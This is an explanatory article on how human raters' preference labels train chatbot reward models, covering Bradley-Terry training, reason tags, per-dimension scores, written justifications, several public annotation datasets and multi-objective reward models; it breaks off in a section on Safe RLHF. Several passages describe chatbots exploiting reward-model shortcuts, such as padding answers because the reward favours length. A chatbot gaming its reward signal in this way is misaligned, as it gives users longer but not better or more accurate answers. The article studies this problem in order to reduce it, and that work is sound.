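# Asking Raters of Chatbot Responses Which Quality Decided Their Preference

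## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. A rater, often a paid contractor, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and many thousands of these marks then guide the training. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each mark records the rater's overall preference, a single judgement of which response is better, all things considered.

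In some annotation schemes, raters do more than pick the response they prefer. They may mark the quality that decided the choice, compare the responses on one quality at a time, score each response on several qualities, or explain the choice in writing. Developers and researchers disagree about whether recording what a bare preference leaves out is worth the extra work.

### From comparisons to a reward model

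*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, or user request. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Other interfaces show two responses and a graded scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training. Lambert also cautions that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

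These comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a score. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. If the responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

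Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap counts, since adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two responses equally, 0.31 when it scores the rater's choice one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores that choice one point lower, so the pairs that the model gets wrong change it most during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, in which the model has to infer a one-number explanation from many comparisons. In the last stage, developers train the chatbot to produce responses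 that the reward model scores highly.

### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a user asks which planet is the hottest, and why. Answer A reads, "Venus. Its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat." Answer B has three paragraphs, with headings and a bulleted list. It names Venus and explains the greenhouse effect well, but it also falsely states that Venus is closest to the Sun. A rater picks B. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two answers, and a mark for B.

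*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward for a response as roughly a weighted sum of its scores on several quality dimensions, the named respects in which people judge responses, such as correctness or style. The response has a score $z_k$ on each dimension, and each dimension has a weight $w_k$ for the case at hand. The preference label in that row records neither the dimensions that decided the choice nor their weights.

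Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, A scores 4 for correctness, 1 for detail and 1 for layout, while B scores 2, 4 and 3. B's reward minus A's is then $-2w_{\text{correctness}} + 3w_{\text{detail}} + 2w_{\text{layout}}$. The last column of the table is for a third answer, C, which names Mercury as the hottest planet. C scores 0 for correctness, 4 for detail, like B, and 1 for layout, like A.

| What the rater weighs | Correctness weight | Detail weight | Layout weight | B's lead over A | Chance of choosing B over A | Chance of choosing C over A |
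|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 73% | 8% |
| Detail only | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| Layout only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |

All three sets of weights give the rater's choice the same probability, and therefore the same loss. Their predictions differ only on C, where a rater who cares about correctness would almost always reject the long wrong answer, while a rater who cares only about detail would usually choose it.

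More comparisons help when the dimensions vary independently, but often they do not. If the more detailed answer were always better laid out too, in the same ratio of 3 to 2, the "detail only" and "layout only" weights would make identical predictions on every pair, and no amount of data could separate them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one. The table also assumes that the rater noticed the error. A rater who cares only about correctness but does not know which planet is closest to the Sun might pick B for its fuller explanation and leave the same label.

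This ambiguity favors length because a reward model can detect length from the text alone, whereas checking a claim about Venus takes knowledge. Even a slight preference for longer responses in the data is enough to make the model reward length. If the longer response wins 60% of comparisons and the model can detect only which response is longer, the loss is lowest when the model scores the longer response $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher in every pair, including the pairs in which it is wrong. The chatbot can then raise its reward by writing more.

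Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect on three datasets. The longer response was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. Scores from the reward models trained on those pairs correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The models had low confidence on most of the training examples, and where their confidence was high, rightly or wrongly, they tended to score the longer response higher. On web question-answering, a chatbot trained on a reward for length alone beat the model it started from in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for a chatbot trained on the learned reward model.

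Those were small models from 2023, and later results are more mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with an incorrect answer, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one. An older model favoured verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, favoured concision and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Penalising length later, while the chatbot trains, also has a side effect. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a small Llama model's responses got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Developers can apply either remedy without knowing why raters chose as they did, which makes the remedies appealing but probably contributes to these problems.

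Raters also differ in their reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model. The criterion a rater applied is one example. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each would win. Suppose 60 of 100 raters judge our two answers on presentation and pick B, while 40 judge on correctness and pick A. B's reward will be 0.41 higher than A's whether those 40 regard the error as a blemish or as disqualifying. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, worry that a model that learns average satisfaction may therefore never learn what to do when truthfulness and safety conflict.

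A correct choice between two responses reveals little about the reasoning behind it, because a judge with only two options can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues tested language models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. In 20–30% of the cases where the models picked the response that humans had preferred, the critique was flawed.

### Four ways to ask for more

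A *reason tag* is a rater's mark, from a fixed list, of the quality dimension that decided the overall preference. Some schemes have raters grade how much each dimension mattered instead. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used such tags to teach a simulated car a person's driving style: after each choice between two trajectories, the person named the feature most responsible for it. Their model of the answer is

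$$P(\text{tag}=f) \propto e^{\beta\, w_f\, |\Delta_f|}$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two options on feature $f$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably people tag. Say that our rater tags "layout", and set $\beta$ to 1. The choice of B left the three rows of the table equally plausible, at a third each. The tag has a probability of 27% under the first row, 21% under the second and 58% under the third, so the layout-only explanation rises from 33% to 54%. The formula has an oddity. Because it ignores direction, the likeliest tag under the first row is "correctness", the one dimension that counted against B. Basu and colleagues mention the obvious repair, which is to admit only features that point the same way as the choice.

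In *per-dimension comparisons*, the rater answers the original question once for each dimension. Our rater would choose A for correctness and B for detail and layout. Unlike the tag, these answers show that the rater noticed the error and preferred B anyway. They also identify the pair as a conflict pair, in which each response is better on at least one dimension. They don't show whether detail or layout decided the preference.

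*Per-dimension scores* rate each response separately, as the 0-to-4 scores above do, so they also record the size of each difference. They distinguish an error that lowers a score by two points from one that lowers it by four. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) notes that even modest numerical feedback can exponentially reduce the information lost in comparisons, though how to design and calibrate that feedback remains an open question. Scores do not supply the weights. All three rows of the table use the same scores, and a developer still has to estimate the weights from many scored pairs or set them by hand before a reward model with several outputs can produce a single verdict.

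A *justification* is a free-text explanation. Our rater might write: "B explains why the heat stays in, and the headings make it easy to follow. The slip about the Sun doesn't matter here." This gives the rater's reasons and shows that the rater noticed the error but gave it little weight. Raters can also give reasons that nobody had put on a list. However, a person or model must convert the text into a training signal, and raters in a hurry write little. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), whose guidelines asked for one or two sentences, justifications averaged 215 characters; in an earlier dataset without that limit, they averaged 483 and mentioned more qualities.

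### How much information a reason adds

A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, a bound that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) derives for the related problem of selecting among training runs. An overall preference between two responses therefore carries at most 1 bit. One more click, to pick a tag from a list of four, adds at most 2 bits and raises the maximum to 3.

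A tag carries less information when it is predictable. If it is clear from the pair of responses that 90% of raters will tag "layout" and the rest will split evenly among the other three options, the tag carries 0.63 bits out of a possible 2. Per-dimension scores are also partly predictable, because they tend to move with the overall verdict. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored responses on helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.85, and the four attributes together accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness.

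Noise also reduces the information in a label. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) includes a simulation in which each rater follows one of four rules and is given the right label for that rule with probability 0.7, and otherwise one of the three wrong labels at random. If the four rules are equally common, such a label gives 0.64 bits of information about the true rule instead of 2. Tags that are both as predictable and as noisy as those in these two examples give only about 0.16 bits. According to the paper, a label is worth keeping only if raters with different labels choose differently. If those who tag "detail" and those who tag "layout" pick the same response every time, the tag doesn't help predict choices.

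An overall preference between two responses also carries less than the one bit it could. If the responses are evenly matched and labelers agree at InstructGPT's rate, one labeler's choice gives about 0.15 bits of information about another's. The number of bits doesn't measure usefulness, however, since a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, ten participants answered 20 questions with tags and 20 without, and afterwards preferred the car trained with tags in 74% of tests. The simulations also favoured letting people answer "I don't know" over forcing them to choose a tag. But the car had only seven features to weigh, all known in advance, while the qualities that matter in a chatbot's prose are neither so few nor all known in advance.

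There are three views on whether to ask raters of chatbot responses which quality decided their preference. Advocates of separate dimensions want labels on each quality, so that a reward model can learn correctness apart from polish. Advocates of overall choices alone reply that enough comparisons already reveal what people value, and that further questions mostly add cost and noise. Others would ask about concrete criteria that a rater can point to in the text rather than abstract qualities. The three sides disagree about whether dimension labels contain anything that the overall choice does not, whether the reasons people state match what predicts their choices, and whether raters form their reasons before they choose or afterwards, to fit the choice. Whether stated reasons match what predicts choices may depend on how concrete the reasons are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*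 (2026), participants' requests for shorter or longer responses tracked the weight that length carried in their ratings, but the general priorities they had stated in a survey, which never named length, added no detectable information about that weight.

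## How annotation schemes ask raters for their reasons

Public datasets contain both raters' judgements of separate qualities and their answers about what decided their choice. The questions for the two sometimes appear consecutively with nearly the same wording, and an analyst who confuses them will misread the data.

Early collections mostly asked raters for judgements rather than reasons. OpenAI trained its reward models for summarisation, WebGPT (a model that answered questions using a web browser) and InstructGPT on overall comparisons. Labelers on the summarisation and InstructGPT projects also judged separate qualities, such as whether a summary was accurate, but mainly so that OpenAI could evaluate its models. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, raters judged helpfulness in one set of conversations and harmlessness in another. They produced 169,352 comparisons, according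 to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). This design separated the two goals without asking raters to explain their choices. But each pair was judged on only one goal, so the data can't show how a rater would weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

### Judgements on each quality

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, every response has scores on five scales, each running from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues print the rating guidelines in *HelpSteer2*, in enough detail for another team to repeat most of the procedure. A rater reads a conversation and two candidate responses to its last message. The rater flags and skips the task if it contains personal information, requires coding or another language, or concerns the assistant itself. Otherwise, the rater scores one response and then the other.

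| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of the request | Helps in part but misses the user's overall goal in some way | Matches the spirit of the request completely |
| Correctness | Everything is wrong or off the task | Mixes correct and incorrect information | Accurate and complete |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Some contradictions or confusing passages | Clear and consistent throughout |
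| Complexity | Children could follow it | A high-school graduate could follow it | Reads like the work of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as it could be | Average length for the request | Long or wordy for the request |

Helpfulness is also called the "overall quality rating" in the guidelines, so HelpSteer2 has four separate dimensions and an overall verdict. Complexity and verbosity describe a response without judging it, and the verbosity rating depends on the request. One worked example uses a prompt for a yes-or-no answer about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

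Raters also tick boxes for particular faults, including incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information, repetition and contradictions. They state how confident they are and pass or fail the response on safety. A rater would tick the box for incorrect information for the long answer about Venus and could give it no more than 2 for correctness, because the guidelines reserve 3 and 4 for responses without false or misleading statements. No question on the form is about how much the error mattered to the rater.

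Raters for MultiPref compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), who trained reward models on the dataset in *ResponseRank*, report that it covers 5,323 prompts and involved 227 crowdworkers. Four workers with different levels of expertise judge each pair. They record which response they prefer overall and which is better for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and whether a preference is slight or clear. They also justify their preferences, and the dataset includes these justifications.

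HUMAINE, from the research-participant platform Prolific, has judgements only. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to evaluate 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side, with every message going to both. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose "Model A better", "Tie" or "Model B better" on four dimensions and for the overall winner. The dimensions are:

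- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

This short list came from a pilot in which 514 people completed six everyday tasks with different models and rated each experience on 30 items. Petrova and her co-authors then used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four groups. For example, participants hardly distinguished a model's effectiveness at the task from its reasoning, so raters may not tell apart all the qualities that a form lists.

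Even four dimensions may be too many for a free conversation. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Someone who has just discussed recipes with two models has had little chance to compare their ethics. To help explain participants' judgments, the researchers had a language model classify the transcripts by topic, complexity and apparent user satisfaction. These labels describe the conversation, but they can't replace asking participants what decided their preference.

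### Questions about the choice itself

Of these datasets, PRISM comes closest to having raters tag their reasons. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them about the same qualities at three points.

1. Before seeing any response, participants rate statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The slider runs from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". These answers are stated priorities, meaning how important a person says a quality is in general.
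2. Participants write an opening prompt and receive up to four responses from different models. They place each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records a score from 1 to 100 but hides the number. The model with the highest score continues the conversation.
3. When the conversation ends, participants return to the winning response from the first exchange. They rate statements such as "The response was well-written" from "Performed very poorly" to "Performed very well".
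4. The next instruction is "Tell us why you chose this response over others." Participants rate endings to the phrase "I chose this response..." from "Very unimportant" to "Very important".
5. Finally, they write about the conversation as a whole: what was good or bad, what was missing and what they would change.

The sliders in steps 3 and 4 cover seven qualities of a response: whether it reflects the participant's values, is well written, is factual, is safe, summarises several viewpoints, is creative, and is helpful and relevant. Participants can mark any quality as not applicable. Each participant was to repeat steps 2 to 5 for six conversations, two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial.

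The answers show why steps 3 and 4 need to be separate. On average, participants rated the winning response 85 out of 100 for safety, but rated the importance of safety to their choice at only 72. That makes sense if the losing responses were usually safe too. A dataset with only the first rating would make safety look like a stronger reason than it was.

PRISM's importance scales still don't show which quality decided the choice. A participant can rate all seven qualities as very important, and the averages are fairly close together, from 62 for creativity to 82.5 for both good writing and helpfulness. The list has no "other" option at this stage and doesn't include length or layout, though Kirk and colleagues did instruct the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, hoping to stop length from swaying people.

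The questions are also awkwardly timed. They concern the first exchange, but participants answer them after a conversation that averages 3.4 turns and about nine minutes. By then they have seen further responses from only the winning model. When two responses tied for the highest score, the software picked the winner at random, so some participants had to explain a choice they hadn't made.

Other datasets have the rater write the reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released preferences and justifications that NVIDIA had collected alongside the HelpSteer2 scores. After scoring both responses, the rater chooses one of seven options: either response can be "much better", "better" or "slightly better" than the other, or the rater can choose "Neither response is valid". NVIDIA left out an "equally good" option to make raters look harder for small differences.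 The rater then justifies the choice in a text box, with little guidance beyond a rule for how to refer to the two responses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the seven options but asked for a justification of only 10 to 50 words. Its raters did not score the responses on separate dimensions as part of this task, so they had to find their own words for their reasons. That probably makes the reasons more independent, because someone who has just filled in scales for correctness, coherence and verbosity already has those words in mind.

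Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters choose one response out of four, continue the conversation and choose again, for two to four turns. For 44% of the comparisons, or about 103,000, they also explain their choice. One rater preferred a response "for its measured advice" on how children develop. Each explanation covers a single choice, whereas PRISM's written comments cover a whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues expect this to make the explanations easier to use in training. However, raters had to write them in English so that the vendor's staff could check the text, although 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. Some raters therefore explained their choices in a second language.

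| Dataset | What each rater records | Asks what decided the choice? | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores per response and fault boxes | No | 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The HelpSteer2 scores, then a preference, then a justification | Yes, in free text | 3 to 5 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | A preference and a short justification | Yes, in free text | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | Preferences overall and on three dimensions, their strength, and justifications | Yes, through justifications | 4 |
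| PRISM | Stated priorities, then a score per response, then performance and importance sliders, then comments | Yes, on seven sliders | 1 |
| HUMAINE | Comparisons on four dimensions and an overall winner | No | 1 |
| Community Alignment | A choice among four responses, often with an explanation | Yes, in free text, for 44% of choices | 1 for a rater's own prompts, at least 10 for 2,582 shared prompts |

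### Whose standards the rater applies

A rater's reason is hard to interpret without the instructions the rater received. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference rank following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and raters should settle trade-offs in that order. They should rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one, and use "slightly better" only when the two answers don't differ in correctness or in following instructions. If everything else is equal, they should prefer the shorter answer.

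Under these rules, the short answer about Venus should beat the long one, because both address the question but only the short one is free of errors, and correctness outranks layout. A rater who liked the long answer should set that preference aside. If the same rater then writes "Response 1 is more accurate", the justification may reflect the rule rather than what attracted the rater. Wang and colleagues credit their guidance for how rarely the justifications mention style. This is a success for a company that wants correct answers, but it makes the justifications weak evidence of what ordinary users care about.

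Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", Community Alignment's instructions tell raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." PRISM likewise has no guidelines on what makes a response good. Reasons from these two datasets are better evidence of people's own preferences, but neither tells raters to look up facts they don't know, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines tell raters to search the internet when they are unsure. HelpSteer3-Preference also encourages searching, though it bans language-model tools, and it adds standards for particular fields, such as whether code has enough comments.

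Meta used the explanations partly to catch careless work. During training, raters had to justify every choice. Auditors graded a sample of the justifications as low, medium or high quality, and a group of 500 raters could proceed only when at least 85% of its graded justifications were medium or high. In the main phase, Zhang and colleagues asked for a justification for 28% of the annotations and removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. These checks and attention tests led to the removal of more than 350 raters. Explanations help catch careless raters because they are hard to write without reading the responses. Auditors can tell whether a reason is specific and fits the text, but not whether it was the rater's actual reason. Raters who want to keep the work will learn to write reasons that sound good.

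### From several raters to one label

HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, all based in the US and hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI. At least three scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the response. NVIDIA then averaged the three sets of scores that agreed best. It dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Quality checks removed many more labels, and about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset.

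NVIDIA measures agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting squares the distance between two labels, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The table combines Wang and colleagues' figures on the scores with figures from the later preference release.

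| Judgement | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Overall preference | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, because those for the scores come from early in the collection, before NVIDIA and the vendor had clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. Still, raters did not agree more about narrow qualities than about the overall verdict. Agreement was lowest on coherence, partly because nearly all the responses were coherent. The average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little.

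The final column overstates how much the raters agreed, because it leaves out labels that disagreed. The effect is clearest for the overall preference, which Wang and colleagues code from -3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). They keep the three closest labels, discard the pair if those labels span more than two points, and otherwise round the average to a whole number. For example, they discard a pair with the labels -3, -1, 2 and 3, because even the closest three span four points. This rule removed 10% of the tasks. A further 22% of the samples had an average of 0 and were not used in training, which left 7,118 pairs. Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.84 after the first filter and to 0.88 after the second. The 0.89 that *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports was also calculated after such filtering.

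The same rule can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose five raters give -2, -2, -1, 2 and 3. The closest three are -2, -2 and -1, so the merged label is -2, "Response 1 is better", and the pair counts as one on which raters agree. Yet two of the five clearly preferred Response 2. They may have been careless, or they may have cared more about layout than the other three did. Their reasons would help to show which, so justifications are probably most useful for pairs like this. But when NVIDIA selects a single justification to represent a pair, it picks one at random from the raters whose preference matches the merged label. A fuller set has 24,698 justifications, an average of 2.7 per pair, and includes pairs that ended in a tie. From both sets, NVIDIA left out the 7.6% of justifications in which the rater never stated which response was better, including some that compared the responses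 one aspect at a time.

Keeping a record of rater disagreement can improve a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref's comparisons by how far the four workers agreed, then trained a reward model to put wider gaps between scores where agreement was higher. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a standard Bradley-Terry model, and it matched that model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. When they ranked comparisons by whether the worker had called the preference slight or clear, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. These results may give a developer some reason to pay for more raters rather than more questions, but the experiment did not test questions about reasons, and a worker's account of what caused a preference may be more reliable than the worker's sense of how strong it is.

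Other evidence also suggests that the quality of the rating process matters a great deal. The original HelpSteer used the same five scales as HelpSteer2 but only one rater per response. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on each dataset and tested how often it scored the better of two responses higher. It did so 66.1% of the time when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. The choice of scales can't explain this difference, because both datasets used the same ones. However, the difference can't all be attributed to the additional raters, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and stronger responses.

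The choice of vendor can also affect the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and the company Translated managed those for other languages. Scale AI's raters most often chose "better", while Translated's labels clustered around the middle of the scale. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences. Either way, the two groups may not mean the same thing by "slightly better".

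### Pay and effort

PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 per person. Across its 8,011 conversations, total pay averaged about £2 each before platform fees, including the time spent on the opening survey. HUMAINE paid the same rate for a median of 15 minutes, which gives £2.25 for five verdicts on one pair of models. Most of that time must have gone on the conversation, so asking for four more verdicts at the end probably added little to the cost. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education, at least twice the rate of the other two. NVIDIA's papers give no pay figures for the HelpSteer datasets.

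HelpSteer3-Preference required less work from raters than HelpSteer2 and its preference release. For each prompt in the earlier datasets, at least three people each gave ten scores, chose a preference and wrote about 100 words. Roughly one in three of the resulting pairs was then filtered out before reward-model training. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three people gave no scores and wrote 30 to 150 words in total, compared with about 300 before. The dataset also grew to 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as before.

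Additional questions may also make response times less informative. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so the time a rater takes can indicate how close a decision was. Kaufmann and colleagues got poor results when they tried to use response times from MultiPref this way. They suspect that the questions about strength, separate qualities and justifications had lengthened the recorded times and weakened their link to preference strength. Recording the time of the overall choice before showing any further question would avoid the problem.

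## The case for training reward models on separate quality dimensions

A single verdict on the two answers about Venus mixes different reasons for preferring one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that a reward model struggles to separate such reasons. If raters judge each quality separately, the model can learn to recognise errors from judgements about errors, and learn about length from judgements about length.

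Separate scores also let a developer inspect and adjust what the model rewards. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward model whose high score for a response comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who can see that split can remove the share for length, but with only the total might not discover the problem until the chatbot has started padding its answers. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer, add that learning from unexplained preferences is "intellectually unsatisfying" and wastes data and computing power.

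There is some evidence that ordinary preference training can make a model lose information about a quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and trained a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from each model's internal representation of a response. With the reward model UltraRM-13B, the classifier was right about helpfulness 74.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Llama 2 13B Chat, a chatbot of the same size. On harmlessness it was right only 54.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the chatbot. A second reward model also scored exactly 54.5%, so the classifier was probably guessing the more common label. But the loss isn't inevitable, since a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.9% on harmlessness, ten points above the corresponding chatbot.

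### Several scores from one network

The simplest design gives one language model several outputs. The network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into an internal representation $f(x,y)$, and each quality dimension $k$ has its own small linear layer, called a regression head, with parameters $v_k$. Training minimises the squared difference between each head's output and the rater's score $z_k$:

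$$\hat z_k = v_k^\top f(x,y), \qquad L = \sum_k (\hat z_k - z_k)^2$$

The developer then combines the outputs into one reward, $R = \sum_k w_k \hat z_k$, with the same weights for every prompt.

HelpSteer2's reward models have five heads. The table below shows the weights Wang and colleagues used for the version built on Llama 3 70B. The scores are invented, on the assumption that the rater who picked B over A fills in HelpSteer2's scales and that the heads reproduce that rater's scores exactly.

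| Dimension | Weight | Score for A | Score for B | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 2 | 3 | +0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 2 | −1.60 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | +0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 1 | 3 | −0.80 |
| **Reward** | | **6.45** | **5.25** | **−1.20** |

A wins by 1.20, even though the rater found B more helpful overall. The developer can see that the error lowers B's score by 1.60 and the length lowers it by another 0.80. A would still lead by 0.40 without the verbosity penalty, and with the penalty in place, B wins only if the weight on correctness falls below 0.20. The pair also gives the network ten numbers to learn from instead of the single one a preference would give. But HelpSteer2 has no dimension for layout, so the rater's liking for B's headings can be recorded mainly in the helpfulness score, where it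 is as hard to identify as before.

The original HelpSteer instead used its heads to label training data. NVIDIA trained a model on 37,120 scored responses to predict the scores, used it to label existing conversations, and taught Llama 2 70B to write responses that match requested scores. A developer could then ask for a 4 on every HelpSteer dimension, or ask for less verbosity and get shorter answers. The resulting chatbot scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are graded by GPT-4. A chatbot that NVIDIA trained with standard RLHF on HH-RLHF's comparisons scored 7.21. The two chatbots differ in both data and training method, so the gap doesn't show that the separate dimensions helped.

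NVIDIA also ran a more informative test, leaving out one dimension at a time. Each omission lowered the MT Bench score, to between 6.92 and 7.17, and leaving out correctness lowered it most. Leaving out overall helpfulness raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues infer that training for helpfulness alone may reduce accuracy somewhat, but the difference is small. Leaving out verbosity also lowered the TruthfulQA score more than leaving out correctness did (to 0.522, against 0.547), so the labels evidently don't correspond neatly to the abilities they are named after.

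On RewardBench, Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. A HelpSteer2 model built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reached 92.0%, the best result as of June 2024. Later reward models have overtaken both HelpSteer2 models, but the comparisons on the same base model are still useful. Llama 3 70B scored 79.1% when NVIDIA trained it on the Open Assistant dataset and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF has only comparisons but still beat the original HelpSteer, whose separate scores didn't make up for having only one rater per response.

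The contribution of the four extra heads is less clear. When Wang and colleagues used only the 340B model's helpfulness score, accuracy fell by just 1.0 percentage point. That drop measures what the other scores add when the developer combines them. It leaves out anything that the network shared by all five heads may have learned from those scores during training.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that this shared learning matters. Its method, SMORM, trains one network with several output heads. One head learns overall preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the others learn HelpSteer2's scores by regression. With Google's small Gemma 2B model and 40,000 preference pairs, the overall head reached 71.0% on RewardBench, compared with 64.2% for the same model trained on the pairs alone. The developer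 can ignore the other heads after training, so no weights are needed to combine their scores. Joint training also helped the regression heads, which averaged 65.4%, up from 55.8% when trained alone on HelpSteer2. The jointly trained model saw more labelled data, which may explain part of the gain.

The same experiments test the claim that separate dimensions protect against shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues optimised a chatbot against each reward model and had a larger reward model judge the results. The prompts were unlike those in the reward models' training data, where shortcuts are most likely to fail. With ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, judged quality did not fall when the chatbot picked the best of many responses, but it fell during reinforcement learning. With SMORM it rose in both tests, so length is evidently not the only shortcut. However, averaging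 an overall reward model with a separately trained set of regression heads did worse than the overall model alone when picking the best of many responses, because the heads were weak. The judge was itself a model trained on human preferences, so it may have missed any bias it shared with the models it was judging.

### A separate model for safety

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by setting a limit on harm. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so every pair has both judgements, unlike in HH-RLHF.

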